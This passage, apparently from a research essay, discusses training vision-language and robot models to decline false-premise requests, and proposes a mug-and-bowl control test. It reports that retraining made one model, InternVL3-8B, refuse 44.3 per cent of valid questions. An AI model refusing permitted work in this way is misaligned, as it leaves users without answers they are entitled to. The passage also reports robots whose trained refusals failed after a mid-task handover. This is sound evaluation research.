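| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The model in the third row declined every time the image was blank, so it would have looked flawless in a test with only blank images. But it had learned to respond to blankness, and it still answered confidently about more than nine in ten of the wrong images. Training on refusals in general, as in the fourth row, did not teach the model to notice a bad image either. Training on an existing set of examples that correct false statements about a genuine image also failed to do so, and left the overall mirage rate at 73.9 per cent.

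Training on all four kinds of image generalised more broadly. When the researchers left one subject, such as chest X-rays, out of the training and then tested the model on it, the mirage rate averaged 9.0 per cent, almost the same as when training covered every subject. So the model had not just memorised which topics to decline. But the test used the same kinds of bad image as the training, and the third row shows how badly a model can do on a kind it was not trained on. Retraining also led to refusals on good images. One retrained version of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined to answer 44.3 per cent of the time when it had the right image.

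A robot's refusal can be just as narrow. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined robot models that had been trained not to perform a certain task, such as turning on a stove. Some of them reliably left the stove alone from the starting position. But when the researchers let the original model begin the task and then handed control to these retrained models halfway through, they turned the stove on every time, because they had learned only not to begin the task.

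Liu and colleagues got a better result by training the model to hold still at every stage of the forbidden task, while continuing to train it on the permitted ones. After a handover, it completed the forbidden task in 1.3 per cent of trials, compared with 99.7 per cent for the original model. It also kept hold of whatever it was carrying, whereas some of the other models had dropped a bottle instead of delivering it. These experiments tested prohibitions rather than false premises, but a robot trained to decline requests for missing objects could have the same gap if all its training examples began with the object already gone.

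### A control for trained refusals

Being trained to decline does not count against a model, any more than being trained to follow instructions does. What matters is whether the refusals keep track of the object when other things change. The simplest control uses two objects and two instructions:

| Instruction | Only the mug is on the table | Only the bowl is on the table |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the mug on the shelf" | Moves the mug | Reports that there is no mug |
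| "Put the bowl on the shelf" | Reports that there is no bowl | Moves the bowl |

A robot that always acts or always declines gets two of the four right, and so does one that decides from the scene alone or the words alone. To get all four right, a robot has to use the words and the scene together.

Ahmed and colleagues also left Qwen2.5-VL-7B untrained and added SigLIP, a separate program that only scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The system declined to answer when the score was low. This combination produced mirages as rarely as the fully trained model, at 6.0 per cent, although it gave fewer correct answers about good images. A matching program of this kind could pass the test with the mug and the bowl, and few people would say that it understood an instruction.

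A habit of refusing whenever the mug is out of sight would fail if the right response depended on something outside the picture. Suppose the robot watches someone put the mug in a cupboard and close the door. In another trial, it watches someone carry the mug out of the house. The table looks the same afterwards and the instruction is the same, but the robot should open the cupboard in the first case and say that the mug has gone in the second. If training covered only mugs that were missing from the start, correct behaviour in both cases would be hard to explain as a habit of refusing.

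The surfboard case suggests a further variation, in which the mug is on the table but the shelf has been removed. A robot that had learned to check only for the object it must pick up would lift the mug and carry it to the wall where the shelf had been.
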